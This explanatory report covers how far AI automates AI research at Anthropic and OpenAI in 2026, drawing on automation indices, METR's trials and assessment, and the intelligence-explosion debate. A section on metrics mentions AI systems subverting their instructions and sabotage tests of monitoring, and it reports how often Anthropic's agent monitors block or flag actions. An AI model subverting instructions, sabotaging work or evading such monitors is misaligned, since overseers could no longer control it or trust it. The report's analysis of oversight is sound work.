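1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail. The most detailed are 378 task categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff do these tasks and how much AI contributes.
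4. A separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

Anthropic then weighted the categories by how much staff time each takes up. Claude led about 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but nothing reached level 5. Five months earlier, Claude led 1 percent, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*.

Part of this leap may come from the scale. A category adds nothing to the 26 percent while it is at level 3, and its whole weight once it reaches level 4. If Claude got slightly better at many tasks just below level 4, the index would jump even though the work had changed little. Claude also did the investigating and the grading, so a consistent mistake on its part would affect every category.

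The index doesn't show how much each task matters. Choosing which idea to try at full scale may take a few hours of discussion and determine the value of months of engineering, but it gets little weight if tasks are weighted by staff time. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the same staff would finish about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, if people spend the time they save on checking its work.

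In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

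Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI explains that this figure is the agents' total running time divided into eight-hour days. Time spent on a failed experiment therefore counts as much as time spent on a discovery. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher's agents used over $600 of computing a day at public prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

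*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour in August. This ratio is higher than OpenAI's, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI's covers only its research organisation.

### Felt and measured speed-ups

Companies often ask their staff how much time AI saves. When Anthropic polled 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

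A controlled trial gives a reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with AI.

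The result doesn't apply to all programming. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in 56 percent less time than those without one. That task was small and self-contained, whereas the programmers in METR's trial worked on projects they already knew well, so they had less to gain from help.

METR's follow-up, published in February (METR 2026), suggests that AI now saves programmers time. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both results are compatible with no saving. The trial had also become less reliable, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial is likely to understate the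 saving.

The tools in both trials are also older than the models that now lead a quarter of Anthropic's work, so the measured times are weak evidence about late 2026. The gap between the programmers' impressions and the measured times is more likely to have lasted. METR (2026) cited this problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

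Another difficulty is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of their work with Claude was of this kind, such as nice-to-have interactive charts. An employee may report saving two days on a chart that would have taken that long by hand. But nobody would have spent those days on it, so the company has gained a chart but no research time.

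### More code than research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the making of a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and running the training. Most of the available numbers are about engineering, and the most quoted figures on output are about code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted, up from a few percent early in 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic concedes this eightfold increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

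Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why engineers could produce eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. So if the amount of code rises eightfold, engineers must be writing more of it per project, and the extra code is presumably worth less. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this model.

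Agents also produce more than people can take in. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Employees now have the extra work of building tools to keep track of their agents.

It is also unclear how much faster models improve when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three guesses about how much faster all research staff would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. The post's own guess is about 5 times, and it estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around 8. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, ten times the speed-up it had observed. The post argues that if staff worked 40 times faster, progress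 would far more than double.

### The pace of model progress

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, an outside organization that had Anthropic's cooperation. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

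METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

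The measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when the analysis included models from every developer. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or it may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

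The estimated speedup also depends on the chosen starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's own estimates from the spring. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or more than four times. But the second estimate depends heavily on a single release, Claude Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6.

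*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, Redwood's guess of a fivefold speed-up looks more plausible than Anthropic's guess of a fortyfold one, because nobody has reported staff working anywhere near 40 times as fast.

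Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

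Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, depends less on the choice of tests. OpenAI published its loss over time in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's in December. Loss has fallen at both companies. But it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, so a company's progress could speed up considerably without any change in its loss curve.

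Even firm evidence that AI had doubled the pace of progress would not establish that progress is self-reinforcing, since partial automation could double the pace once without increasing it further. METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. It also reports that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

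### What companies ought to measure

Most public data on AI's research ability come from tests, which may not reflect what happens inside a company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the work itself and for its effects on progress and oversight. It recommends that companies and outside organisations track these metrics, with support from governments.

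One measure is the capital share of research spending, the part of the budget spent on things such as compute rather than people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company simply trains bigger models. Another measure is how researchers divide their time. If they stop writing code and mostly direct agents, AI has taken over that part of the job, even if survey answers suggest otherwise. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research.

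Other metrics concern control of AI systems. Companies would count incidents in which an AI subverts its instructions. They could also tell an AI to sabotage an experiment to see whether their monitoring catches it, and they could review past defects to learn how long each went unnoticed.

According to Anthropic's September figures, reported by IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review roughly the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000. The low blocking rate is reassuring only if the first system catches most of the actions it should, and we can't tell that from the number it blocked.

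Nobody has settled what should happen when measures of AI's role in AI research get high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of productivity and agent use, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit automated research.

### Years in months, or a loop that is too weak

Two readings of this evidence appeared a day apart in September 2026. The more dramatic is the paper that GovAI summarises. More than 20 researchers wrote it, including Alan Chan of the metrics paper, neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

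Some argue that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now do research on leading models, and copies of an AI that matched them might add the equivalent of millions more.

The paper's evidence is the company figures, including the rise from 1 to 26 percent, and the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that last months. The paper predicts that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hardest to automate, but it doesn't treat this as certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles that the paper acknowledges, including a shortage of compute and slow training runs.

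In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he calculates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simple version of such a loop, progress sustains itself when every gain leads to another of the same size. If the loop is one-fifth as strong, a gain of 10 points leads to a further 2, then 0.4, and so on. The total is 12.5 points, so the feedback adds only a quarter to the original gain. At one-tenth of the self-sustaining strength, it adds about a ninth.

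Naam argues that real research is harder than the tests, so a model can score much higher without being much more useful. Large increases in AI activity also bring sharply diminishing returns. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and just keeping up the recent pace of research has taken exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed to prevent research from slowing down, with little left over to speed it up.

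Naam thinks OpenAI's data show how weak the loop is. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays for each human workday, which would have quadrupled its research labour if an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's. OpenAI does not claim that its research has sped up anywhere near fourfold, and it warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

The GovAI paper gives a partial answer. While people still do essential tasks, they limit how much the extra agents can achieve, so we would expect weak feedback today even if the fully automated loop were strong. Naam's claim also covers full automation, but it extrapolates from measurements made when AI led little of the work to a period when AI would do all of it, and Naam agrees that better data are needed.

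The growth models are inconclusive. Tadepalli's calibration, for example, put the efficiency ratio only slightly above the threshold. The small experiments with self-modifying agents have shown improvement, but not runaway improvement, which fits either view.

METR's assessment, published in November, weakens Naam's view that there were no signs of acceleration, because it found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. It does much less to weaken the claim that the loop can't sustain itself, since a weak loop can still produce a one-time rise. Naam's reading implies that the pace will level off over the next few years as AI's share of the work grows from a quarter towards the whole, while the GovAI paper's reading implies that it could keep rising.

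Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, is undecided. He wrote in his introduction to the essay that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without an explosion. Then in November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he came to doubt that the intelligence explosion is the right debate to have about safety.

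### Forecasts of full automation

According to GovAI, some experts think AI could take over AI research completely within the next few years. They base this on trends in test scores and other evidence.

Such trends could suggest dates that are too early, because tests consist mostly of well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report that METR cautioned that the acceleration at Anthropic might not extend beyond these to "messy" ones.

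Naam sees no evidence that a sudden explosion will come soon, but concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this forecast could be wrong too. Naam doubts that even fully automated research would cause one, so the experts could be right about automation without Naam being wrong about the explosion.
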